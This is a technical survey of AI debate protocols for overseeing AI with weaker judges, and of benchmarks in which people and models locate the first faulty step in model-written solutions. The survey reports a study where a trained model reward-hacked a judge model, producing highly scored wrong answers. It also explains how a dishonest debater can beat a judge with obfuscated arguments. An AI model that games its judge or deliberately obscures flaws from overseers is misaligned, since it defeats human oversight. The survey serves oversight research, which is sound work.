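Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof of several thousand pages in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake in the proof. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until their dispute is about a single logical inference. The judge may be able to check its form without understanding its terms. Alice has to name the first mistake because this commits her to accepting everything before it. Otherwise she could object to one statement after another and never lose.

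Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with a modest amount of computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The hope for real debaters is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical claim. The assumption matters in prime counting, for example. The fastest method they cite for counting the primes of up to n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so for numbers of 200 binary digits a real Bob could not work out which half of Alice's count is false.

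### A debate about a program run

If the derivation is a program run of manageable length, Bob can always find the false half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this case as the warm-up in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the verifier needs far less. For a program of 1,024 steps, the protocol works as follows:

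1. A claims that the program's answer is "yes" and states its complete state after step 512.
2. B says whether the error is in the first or the second half.
3. A states the middle state of that half, B chooses again, and so on for ten rounds.
4. The verifier checks that every state A gave is a possible state of the program, and that the one remaining step leads from the state before it to the state after it.

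If A's answer is wrong, A's claim about at least one half of the disputed range must be false in every round. B can find a false half by running the program through the first half of the range, which takes 1,024 steps in the first round, 512 in the second, and about 2,000 in all. If A's answer is right, A can always give the true middle state, and B's choices can't lead to a bad step.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives the work required for any program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. The side that is right always wins. The provers' work grows with T log T, which is little more than the work of running the program. The verifier's work grows with S log T, because it reads about log T states of size S, or about thirty states for a run of a billion steps.

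Some steps of the program may require a person's judgement, for example on whether a clause in a contract is acceptable. During the debate, both provers predict what the person would say. The verifier asks a real person only if the last disputed step requires human judgement, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the run.

Unlike the refereed games with hash trees, this protocol has the verifier read each state in full. With one gigabyte of memory and 1,024 steps, the verifier would read about ten gigabytes, compared with 3.3 kilobytes using hash trees. The protocol needs no assumptions about hashes, but like the refereed games, it depends on an opponent who can work out which half is false.

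### Flaws that neither debater can locate

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong although neither knew where the error was.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors. To support this, they pick some number X and argue that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false but can't say which. An opponent who could always tell which range contains a factor could find the smaller prime by binary search in about 1,024 questions, which would break encryption that relies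 on such numbers.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest one can then answer in the same way, claiming that the proof must have a mistake but that its location is unknown. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof.

The researchers were more worried by their physics debates, which covered problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were contractors who had answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problem. The researchers believed that, for every physics question in the study, they could construct an argument for a wrong answer that a judge couldn't distinguish from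 an honest argument. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the argument held the mistake.

Honest arguments were also long. Two had about thirty claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to decide for the honest side.

This evidence is informal. Barnes and Christiano give example arguments but no success rates, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, the reply was "not systematically".

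They also show that the trick works in pure logic, for any false claim P. The dishonest debater picks a statement Q whose truth nobody in the debate can determine, then makes two subclaims: "Q implies P" and "(Q implies P) implies P". Together they prove P. Since an implication is false only if its premise is true and its conclusion is false, exactly one of the subclaims is false:

| Q | "Q implies P" | "(Q implies P) implies P" |
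|---|---|---|
| true | false | true |
| false | true | false |

Anyone who can't tell whether Q is true can't tell which subclaim is false. The dishonest debater can split the false subclaim again with a new statement, and ten levels of splits give a tree of 1,024 final claims, exactly one of which is false. The debater doesn't have to write out this tree, because the debate only needs the ten splits along the path that the opponent chooses.

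### Ten blind choices

If Bob can only guess which half is false, he has a one-half chance of being right in each round and a 1/1,024 chance of being right in all ten. Checking one of the 1,024 final claims at random has the same chance of finding the flaw, and it takes one question instead of ten rounds. For a 95% chance of exposing Alice, Bob needs the judge to check 973 different final claims, the same number that a checker sampling the ledger's lines at random would need.

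Partial knowledge helps, but errors compound. Bob reaches the flaw in 0.6% of debates if he picks the false half 60% of the time, and in 35% if he picks it 90% of the time.

A judge can't solve the problem by changing who wins when nobody finds a flaw. If Alice wins, a dishonest Alice can win with an obfuscated argument almost every time. If Bob wins by saying that there is a mistake somewhere, he can defeat any honest argument that is long enough. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which every checked claim is true, except in the rare debate that reaches the flaw.

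Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument can be trusted only if a random search would find its flaws. Either the argument must be small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or it must be robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. An expert may know the answer from long experience, but an explanation that a layperson could check step by step would be far too long to search.

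In complexity terms, this replaces PSPACE with a much smaller class, MA, which contains the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check with the help of random choices. A reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and then quote passages from each other's. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments the debaters have time to write.

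### Writing the whole argument out

The main protocols in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues work within that limit. B reads every step of A's written argument and picks the one for the verifier to check, so B never has to guess which half is false. The trick with RSA-2048 fails because A would have to write out the test of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

Both provers' work therefore grows with the length of the full argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) call "a significant sacrifice". For example, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, even the pieces no reviewer would question.

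Uncertain human judgements need a more elaborate protocol, because a dishonest debater could exploit chance. Suppose a simulation includes twenty coin tosses and Alice reports heads for all of them. Each toss is plausible, but the whole sequence has a probability of less than one in a million. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that simple halving can't catch this kind of lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol handles each step as follows:

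1. A states the probability that the answer to the next question is "yes", for example that a person would call a certain study flawed.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than A's probability, the answer is "yes", and otherwise it is "no".
4. B either accepts A's probability, and the debate moves on, or stops the debate and disputes it.
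5. If B stops, the verifier puts that one question to many people and compares the share of "yes" answers with A's probability. A wins if they are close enough, and otherwise B wins.

If A says 0.75 and the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.91, the sum is 1.53, which becomes 0.53. That is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, the result is too, and neither side can steer it. To keep the numbers secret, each debater answers through a separate copy that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Barnes and Christiano had already introduced such copies, under the name cross-examination, to stop debaters from changing what they meant by an earlier statement.

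The side with the right answer wins with a probability of at least 60%, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this probability. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in individual judgements affect the final result. With the constants in the proof, the verifier needs about 20 million votes on the disputed question even if K is 1, because it has to detect an error of about 1/600 in A's probability. This number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it is far too large for anyone to run the protocol as written.

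Ignoring constants, the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. If the conclusion requires a "yes" to all T questions, and each "yes" is nearly certain, K is about T. Asking people about every step would then take less effort.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion but changes who chooses the branch. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses the subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is most wrong. Bob only has to estimate reasonably where a flaw might be, without having to locate it.

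Suppose the question is whether a proof with two parts is sound, which requires both parts to be sound. The judge has time to check one part. The debate takes five steps:

1. Alice says "sound" or "flawed", and Bob states the probability that the proof is sound. A random draw comes out as "sound" with Bob's probability, and Alice receives 0.25 if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and names the two parts as her subclaims.
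3. Bob gives a probability for each combination: both parts sound, only part 1, only part 2, or neither. A random draw picks one combination, which counts as 1 if both parts are sound and as 0 otherwise. If Alice said "too low", she receives half of the difference between this number and Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
4. Alice chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high.
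5. The judge checks that part, and Alice receives the full difference between the verdict (1 or 0) and Bob's probability, with the sign she chose.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In a longer debate, steps 2 to 4 repeat for each level of the tree. Step 3 requires combinations because the parts may be linked. If Bob knows that exactly one part is flawed, assigning 50% to each doesn't express this. Barnes and Christiano earlier dealt with the same problem by asking debaters for conditional probabilities.

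If the proof is sound and Alice knows it, she says "sound" and then "too low" each time. The table shows her average payments for four ways Bob might play.

| Bob's estimates | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the proof and for both parts | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for the proof, then 100% for both parts | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the proof, all the doubt on part 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
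| 20% for the proof, the doubt split evenly between the parts | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Bob's best choice is to be honest. Doubting the proof saves him 0.20 in step 1, but he loses more than that later, because either his estimates for the parts contradict his estimate for the whole or the judge's verdict contradicts his estimate for a part.

Suppose exactly one part is flawed and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the proof has no chance of being sound and that each part has a 50% chance. If Alice says "sound", she receives nothing in step 1 and nothing in step 3, because Bob's estimates are consistent. In step 5 she gains or loses 0.5 with equal probability. She therefore averages zero, but would average 0.25 by admitting that the proof is flawed. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which part is flawed, so Alice would win half the time by lying.

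The same reasoning applies to the tree with 1,024 final claims and one flaw. Bob says each final claim is true with probability 1,023/1,024. If Alice says "too low", she gains 1/1,024 in almost every debate and loses 1,023/1,024 in one out of 1,024, so she gains nothing on average.

### Stability and the two guarantees

In the last row of the table, Bob was wrong by 0.4 about each part but by 0.8 about the whole proof. If the proof had a hundred parts, he could still be wrong by 0.8 about the whole while being wrong by only 0.008 about each part. An honest Alice would then gain almost nothing by challenging any single part.

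Stability limits this. A split is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are linked. The two-part proof has ρ = 2, and a conclusion that needs all n subclaims has ρ = n. The payments grow by a factor of ρ at each level, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1 in the example, so that Alice's later gains outweigh what Bob saved by lying earlier.

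A majority is much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug found that it works. The majority would change only if about a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were wrong. If Bob spreads his doubt evenly, he has to be wrong by 0.25 about each favourable study to overturn the conclusion completely, so ρ is 4, whether there are thirty studies or thirty thousand.

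For a debate with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side:

- **An honest Alice** receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. She must be able to answer every subclaim, and her splits must be ρ-stable.
- **An honest Bob** can hold any Alice to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that she answers correctly. This doesn't require stability, and it holds even if Alice uses obfuscated arguments. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the increase is limited.

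The two-part proof has one level and ρ = 2, which gives an honest Alice the 0.25 in the table.

Bob's guarantee applies on average over many questions, so he may still lose on a particular one. His strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times in training for each update to her. Their proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, because the procedure that constructs him requires the right answers. His size also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. By the theorem's formula, he would have to be over 80 million times larger for ten subclaims than for two, so the method suits splits into a few parts.

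The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint's definition of stability mistakenly limited changes in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that part 2 is sound given that part 1 is. The corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities, the chance that each part is sound regardless of the other. In the last row of the table, Bob is wrong by 0.4 about the marginal probability of part 2, but by 0.67 about its probability given that part 1 is sound. Only the marginal probability passes to the next round, so that is the one Alice can challenge. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and corrected the error.

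### Whether this goes beyond random search

The objection to prover-estimator debate as a general solution follows from Barnes and Christiano's earlier conclusion that random search works for robust arguments, since stability is a form of robustness. A chain of 1,024 steps that must all be right can be halved ten times, with ρ = 2 at each level. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest play is then about 1/2^10, so training needs on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal, about as many as blind guessing needs.

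*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection precise. Its new protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, which all four authors worked on, but Bob chooses subclaims by sampling. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to errors in her answers, and Alice loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues there until a person judges the last claim.

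Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a finding, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of those 66 answers must then be false, so an answer picked at random from them has about a one in four chance of being false. If she had claimed only 50 of 99, a single false answer could have changed the majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. The protocol rejects such a narrow claim even if it is true.

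If Alice's original answer is wrong, the debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With two levels of 99 subclaims each and ρ = 4, this is 1/16, so 47 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching her, even though the tree has 9,801 final claims. With ten halvings of a 1,024-step chain, the chance is 1/1,024, the same as for a blind Bob. The protocol is also simpler to train than prover-estimator debate, because honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

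Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To give the right verdict 95% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements. For the 1,024-step chain, this is 922 judgements, close to the 973 checks of random sampling. This result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, because in that protocol Bob examines every step himself before the judge checks one.

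*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* does not claim to solve the problem for every kind of argument. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses on average, because the judge can't tell those arguments from false ones. The paper treats this as the safer error and argues that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. For mathematics, where long chains are unavoidable, it suggests requiring proofs in Lean and leaving only the less precise claims to debate. This would help if most claims fall clearly into one group or the other, which the paper describes as an optimistic hope.

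Li and colleagues see two other ways forward. Bob might be able to exploit the limits that Alice also has on her computing power, or researchers might find a weaker assumption than a complete black box, although Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

### Experiments with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used reasoning tasks on long texts with verifiable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but their subtitle describes the outcome as "incentive misalignment". One possible reason for a gap between theory and practice is that the proof guarantees that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

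*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, used a simpler form of debate. Researchers trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards from a judge model. When they trained a single model this way, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell because the model had learned to produce answers that the judge scored highly even when they were wrong. Training two models to debate each other could reduce this effect. The researchers could measure the effect because they had the correct answers, but the study doesn't show whether a debater can find a flaw in an argument that its opponent has deliberately obscured.

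Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate gave better results only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability. The pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge.

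## How accurately models and people name the first faulty step

The earlier calculations for random sampling and binary search used assumed error rates, for example that a checker flags 90% of faulty steps. Researchers have measured real ones, mostly by asking people and language models to find the first faulty step in model-written solutions. Both people and models are much better at noticing that a solution contains an error than at locating it.

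### Benchmarks for finding errors

*ProcessBench* made finding the first faulty step a standard test in 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. The solutions average five to nine steps. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which it identifies the first faulty step and the share of error-free solutions that it passes, so a judge that flags every solution or passes every solution scores zero.

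OpenAI's o1-mini did best in the original test with 87.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Every model scored lower on harder problems, and o1-mini fell from 93.2 on school arithmetic to 82.4 on the hardest set. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives newer results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 400 school arithmetic problems. Reading each solution once, the model named the first faulty step in 81% of the faulty solutions but also wrongly flagged 21% of the sound ones. With a method that Wang and colleagues designed, it found the same share of faults and flagged only 5% of the sound solutions. Its score was then 87.4, still below o1-mini's 93.2 on the same problems.

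A process reward model uses less compute than a judge that writes out a critique, because it only gives each step a score. The one in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) estimates, after each step, the probability that the solution so far is valid. It marks the first step where this probability drops below 50% as the first faulty step. On *ProcessBench* it did better than a conventional scorer trained in the same setup, but a model trained on many more step labels did best.

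*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on longer texts. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 solutions from models that reason at length, divided into 16 sections on average. Judges have to find every faulty section, not only the first. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. These judges are now old, but the effect of length on their performance is relevant to long derivations. Models that read the whole solution did worse as it got longer. Process reward models, which scored the sections one after another, performed about equally well at any length but did worse overall.

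Even a weak scorer can help a checker decide where to look first. In DeltaBench, the five sections that the best process reward model scored lowest included 83% of the faulty ones, counting at most five per solution. Five sections picked at random from 16 would include about 31%. Some solutions are short, which makes both methods look better than they would on long ones, but the gap supports checking suspicious steps before sampling the rest.

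A model may also be poor at judging its own solutions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own solutions than on other models' solutions.

### How far people agree

*ProcessBench* recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and gave them reference solutions, because they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. *ProcessBench* discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the remaining faulty solutions, the first three annotators were unanimous on 67% of the school problems but only 48% of the hardest ones. On sound solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%.

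In a trial round for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently labelled the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same first faulty step only 43% of the time, and their choices were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

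Either of two neighbouring steps can often be defended as the first faulty one. If a model picks a formula that doesn't apply and puts numbers into it in the next step, one reader may blame the choice and another the calculation. Readers also look in different places. Of the nine experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed, some started with the model's plan, others with key assumptions, and others with passages where the model repeated itself.

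In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all 237 through a debate. When both groups named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which group had proposed which label, deciding the labels of 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer but a false step.

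A judge's score on this test therefore partly reflects agreement with a debatable label. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the faulty step, the model judges located the error more often, but still in only 38% of cases without access to the right answer. These solutions probably also have the clearest errors.

### Eight model judges on physics solutions

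Yeadon and colleagues gave the solutions to eight judges that had not taken part in the debate. Each judge first read a whole solution without knowing the right answer.

| Judge | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 (with little reasoning) | 39% | 10% |
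| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |

The first judge flags nearly everything, so its high hit rate doesn't show that it can detect faults. Only the last two judges separate faulty solutions from sound ones well, and even they miss about a quarter of the faulty ones.

The judges then repeated the task with more or less information. The table gives averages over the eight judges. Guessing would again give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

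| What the judge sees | Balanced accuracy | Faulty solutions in which it names the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 0.614 | 20% |
| The whole solution | 0.637 | 26% |
| The solution and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 29% |
| The solution and an answer certified as correct | 0.796 | 38% |
| The certified answer, after a first verdict without it | 0.783 | 42% |

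The certified answer helped the judges much more with detection than with location. It cut the share of faulty solutions they missed from 38% to 17%. But in the solutions they flagged, they named the right step 45% of the time with the answer and 42% without it. Yeadon and colleagues also score the judges on a scale from 0 for flags placed at random to 1 for perfect location. The average rises from 0.20 to 0.31 with the answer, so chance does not explain all of the improvement.

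Giving judges the certified answer also moved their flags later. The share of faulty solutions in which the judge flagged a step after the first faulty one rose from 21% to 35%, while the share with a flag before it fell from 15% to 11%. The judges may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first step that looked odd, although the experiment can't confirm this. Someone who asks a model to find the error behind a conclusion they know is wrong should therefore also check the steps before the one it names. Checking only the adjacent steps is not enough, because with the certified answer about half of the faulty solutions had no flag within one step of the error.

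Showing one step at a time gave the worst results. The judge saw the problem and the solution up to the current step, and decided whether that step introduced the first error. It could raise a false alarm at every step, and one was enough to flag the whole solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged 3%. This setup changes several things at once, so the worse results can't be attributed to hiding the later steps alone.

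In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues certified wrong answers as correct. In 177 cases, a judge had located the error exactly without being given an answer. When the researchers then certified the solution's own wrong answer, the judge passed the solution in 98 of these cases, compared with two when they certified the true answer. When they certified a wrong answer that conflicted with a sound solution, judges raised 199 new false alarms, 165 of which blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge who is mistakenly told that the conclusion is wrong is therefore likely to find a fault that isn't there.

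### Where an error arises and where it shows

Wang and colleagues offer a reason why judging steps in order can flag the wrong step. A mistaken step may look plausible enough to pass, and later steps then follow from it, so the checker flags an error only when a consequence of the mistake becomes absurd.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 are medically reasonable, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although these cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A method called GoV, which checks a solution block by block from the start, flags step 5. Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, flags step 2, which matches the label. GoV found a faulty step, but not the first one.

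PRO has three stages:

1. For each step, a model answers two questions: does the step follow from the problem and the steps accepted so far, and does the next step follow from it?
2. If the answers are "yes" and "no", the model splits the two steps into smaller ones and checks them again. The first problem that remains is the place where the error shows.
3. The model lists up to five steps that could be the source, including that place. It rewrites each one, checks whether the new version fits its neighbours, and chooses the most likely source.

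Wang and colleagues prove that adding the second question never delays the first alarm, and that a checker that asks only the first question misses some inconsistencies. But the earlier alarm can be in the wrong place. In the ledger, the second question raises an alarm at line 699 because line 700 doesn't follow from it, even though line 699 is correct. A reliable checker gains nothing from the second question here, because line 700 fails the first question anyway. Looking ahead helps a fallible checker by giving it another chance to notice a bad link, and the third stage then has to work out which end of the link is at fault.

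The results fit this reading. With Qwen2.5 32B on the school problems, a version with none of the three parts identified the right step in 56% of faulty solutions. Adding look-ahead and step splitting, but not the final choice among candidates, lowered this to 45%. All three parts together raised it to 68%.

The next table compares GoV with PRO on the school problems and on 450 medical solutions, half of them with a planted error. Each cell gives GoV's result first.

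| Model | School: first faulty step named | School: sound solutions passed | Medical: first faulty step named | Medical: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 68% | 95% → 94% | 28% → 40% | 82% → 71% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71% → 77% | 97% → 91% | 29% → 38% | 80% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% → 81% | 95% → 95% | 34% → 42% | 59% → 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% → 71% | 93% → 93% | 12% → 27% | 88% → 87% |

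On the school problems, PRO is barely better than GoV. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference is two of the 207 faulty solutions. On the medical problems, PRO finds clearly more errors, in most cases with more false alarms, but still misplaces or misses most of them. In a third test, on arithmetic problems of adjustable depth, Llama 3.3 scored 99% at the smallest size and 47% at the largest with GoV, compared with 98% and 57% with PRO. This supports the idea that the gap between source and symptom grows with length. However, both the medical and the arithmetic errors were planted and may not resemble the ones that models make themselves.

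### Competing definitions of the first error

These studies don't all look for the same step. The difference is easiest to see in one solution. A shop buys 40 boxes of 12 pens at 50 cents a pen, throws away the 10% that are damaged and sells the rest at 80 cents each. A model calculates the profit as follows:

| Step | Text | Step check | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop has 40 × 12 = 460 pens. | fails | fails |
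| 2 | Checking again, 40 × 12 = 480. | passes | passes |
| 3 | They cost 240 dollars, or 5 dollars a box. | fails (it is 6) | passes |
| 4 | The shop throws away 10 pens. | fails (it is 48) | fails |
| 5 | It sells 470 pens for 376 dollars. | passes | fails |
| 6 | So it sold 90% of the pens and made 136 dollars. | fails (470 is 98% of 480) | fails |

The correct profit is 105.60 dollars. Which step is the first error depends on the definition:

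- **First false claim:** step 1, even though the model corrects it immediately. Yeadon and colleagues use this definition. In their instructions, if step 2 misreads a height as 2R instead of R and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer, the label is step 2.
- **First unrecovered error:** step 3, because the model never corrects the price per box. Nothing later depends on it.
- **Originating error:** step 4, which caused the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues want to trace a visible failure back to this kind of step.

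A checker who reads "10" as "10%" passes step 4 and notices the problem only at step 6, which is where the error shows.

The definition also changes how many solutions count as faulty. In the physics study, 107 of the 237 solutions contain a false claim. Excluding the eight right-answer solutions in which the model abandoned or repaired its mistake leaves 99, and counting only errors that led to a wrong answer leaves 83. In one of the eight, a model claimed that a certain matrix had rank one but later calculated the correct rank and returned to the right bound, so the state was right again after a faulty step. In another solution, a model made the same sign error in two factors, and the errors cancelled when it multiplied them.

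Binary search on the pen calculation checks the states after steps 3 and 4 and ends at step 4, where the error originates. Random step sampling may report step 1, 3, 4 or 6. If the label is the first false claim, binary search counts as wrong even though it found the step that needs repair. A comparison of the two methods has to define the faulty step in a way that suits how the checker wants to use the result.

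Researchers who train models usually look for the originating error, because they want to know where a different step would have led to a right answer. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a model compare its failed solution with a reference solution, identify the first wrong step and write a replacement. They tested this on 334 problems that a small model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuing from the original wrong step succeeded 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.56% for the replacement. This is only indirect evidence that the model had found the right place, because the replacement could have succeeded by passing on a hint from the reference solution.

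*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of restarting a model's failed solutions during training, either from a random step or from the first step the model itself considers wrong. Restarting from the step the model identified gave better results across ten benchmarks. Precise location still mattered, because restarts led to a right answer nearly twice as often when the steps kept from the failed solution contained no error.

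Errors also occur at different points in short and long solutions. In *ProcessBench*, many errors are in the first few steps, so reading from the top finds them quickly. In the long failed solutions that Yang and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro located more than 60% of the first errors after step 50.

### Error rates for step checks and state checks

The one-step-at-a-time condition of the physics study is the closest of these experiments to a step check. On average, the judges' first flag was on the first faulty step in 20% of faulty solutions and on the wrong step in 38%, and they flagged nothing in the other 42%. A judge whose first flag came too early may still have flagged the faulty step afterwards, but one whose first flag came too late had already passed it. The average judge therefore flags the first faulty step between 20% and 58% of the time, well below the 90% assumed earlier.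 At that rate, checking every line of the ledger once would miss the bad line at least 42% of the time.

False alarm rates differ widely between judges. Fable 5 flagged 3% of sound solutions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 82%. If a sound solution has ten steps and a judge's errors at different steps are independent, those rates correspond to about 0.3% and 16% of sound steps. On the ledger, Fable 5 would then raise about three false flags and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 160.

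State checks are much more reliable when the judge can compare the state with a trusted value, as the ledger's checker can with the bank's record. Given the certified answer, every judge flagged at least 86% of the solutions with a wrong answer, and the best flagged 99%. Qwen3 32B, one of the weakest judges without the certified answer, flagged 96% with it. These figures are for final answers, which are usually one number or formula. A state in the middle of a derivation may contain many facts, and none of these experiments tested judges on such a state.

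When there is no trusted value to check a state against, the closest available measurement is how often judges are wrong about a whole solution. Assuming faulty and sound solutions are equally common, the average judge was wrong about 36% of the time and Fable 5 about 16%. At those error rates, a plain binary search over 1,024 steps would succeed 1% of the time with the average judge and 18% with Fable 5. Real state checks could be less accurate, because the judges had read every step, which a state check is meant to avoid, and the physics solutions were only about a dozen steps long. They could also be more accurate, because the judges had to look for any false claim, and a state can be right despite one.

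On hard problems, scoring each state by how often a model reaches the right answer from it does not reveal where a solution went wrong. In Yang and colleagues' data, the model succeeded 0.073% of the time when it continued from just before the located error and 0.071% when it continued from the error itself. Detecting such a small difference would take an impractical number of attempts.

The physics errors were ordinary mistakes, so the rates don't apply to an author who hides a fault deliberately. Seven of the eight judges ran at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the experiment can't show whether repeated checks by the same judge would correct each other's errors. Majority voting and noisy binary search both rely on that correction.

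## Binary search with a language model as the judge

Researchers have adapted binary search to text written by language models in two ways. In the first, a judge model reads the remaining range and chooses the half it thinks contains the error. In the second, a model continues the solution from its midpoint several times. The search moves to the second half if any continuation reaches the known answer, and to the first half if none does.

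### The decisive error in an agent's log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested the first design on logs of teams of agents, in which one agent might browse the web while another reads files. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 teams. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm assembled a team to suit the task, and these logs have 5 to 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps each.

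The judge has to name the step with the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They assume that every action after the corrected one is also correct. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake of any kind decisive, because correcting it would leave no mistakes in the run, and the run would succeed. Their instructions to annotators differ from this definition. If several agents made mistakes, annotators had to pick the agent with the most serious one and then a step by that agent.

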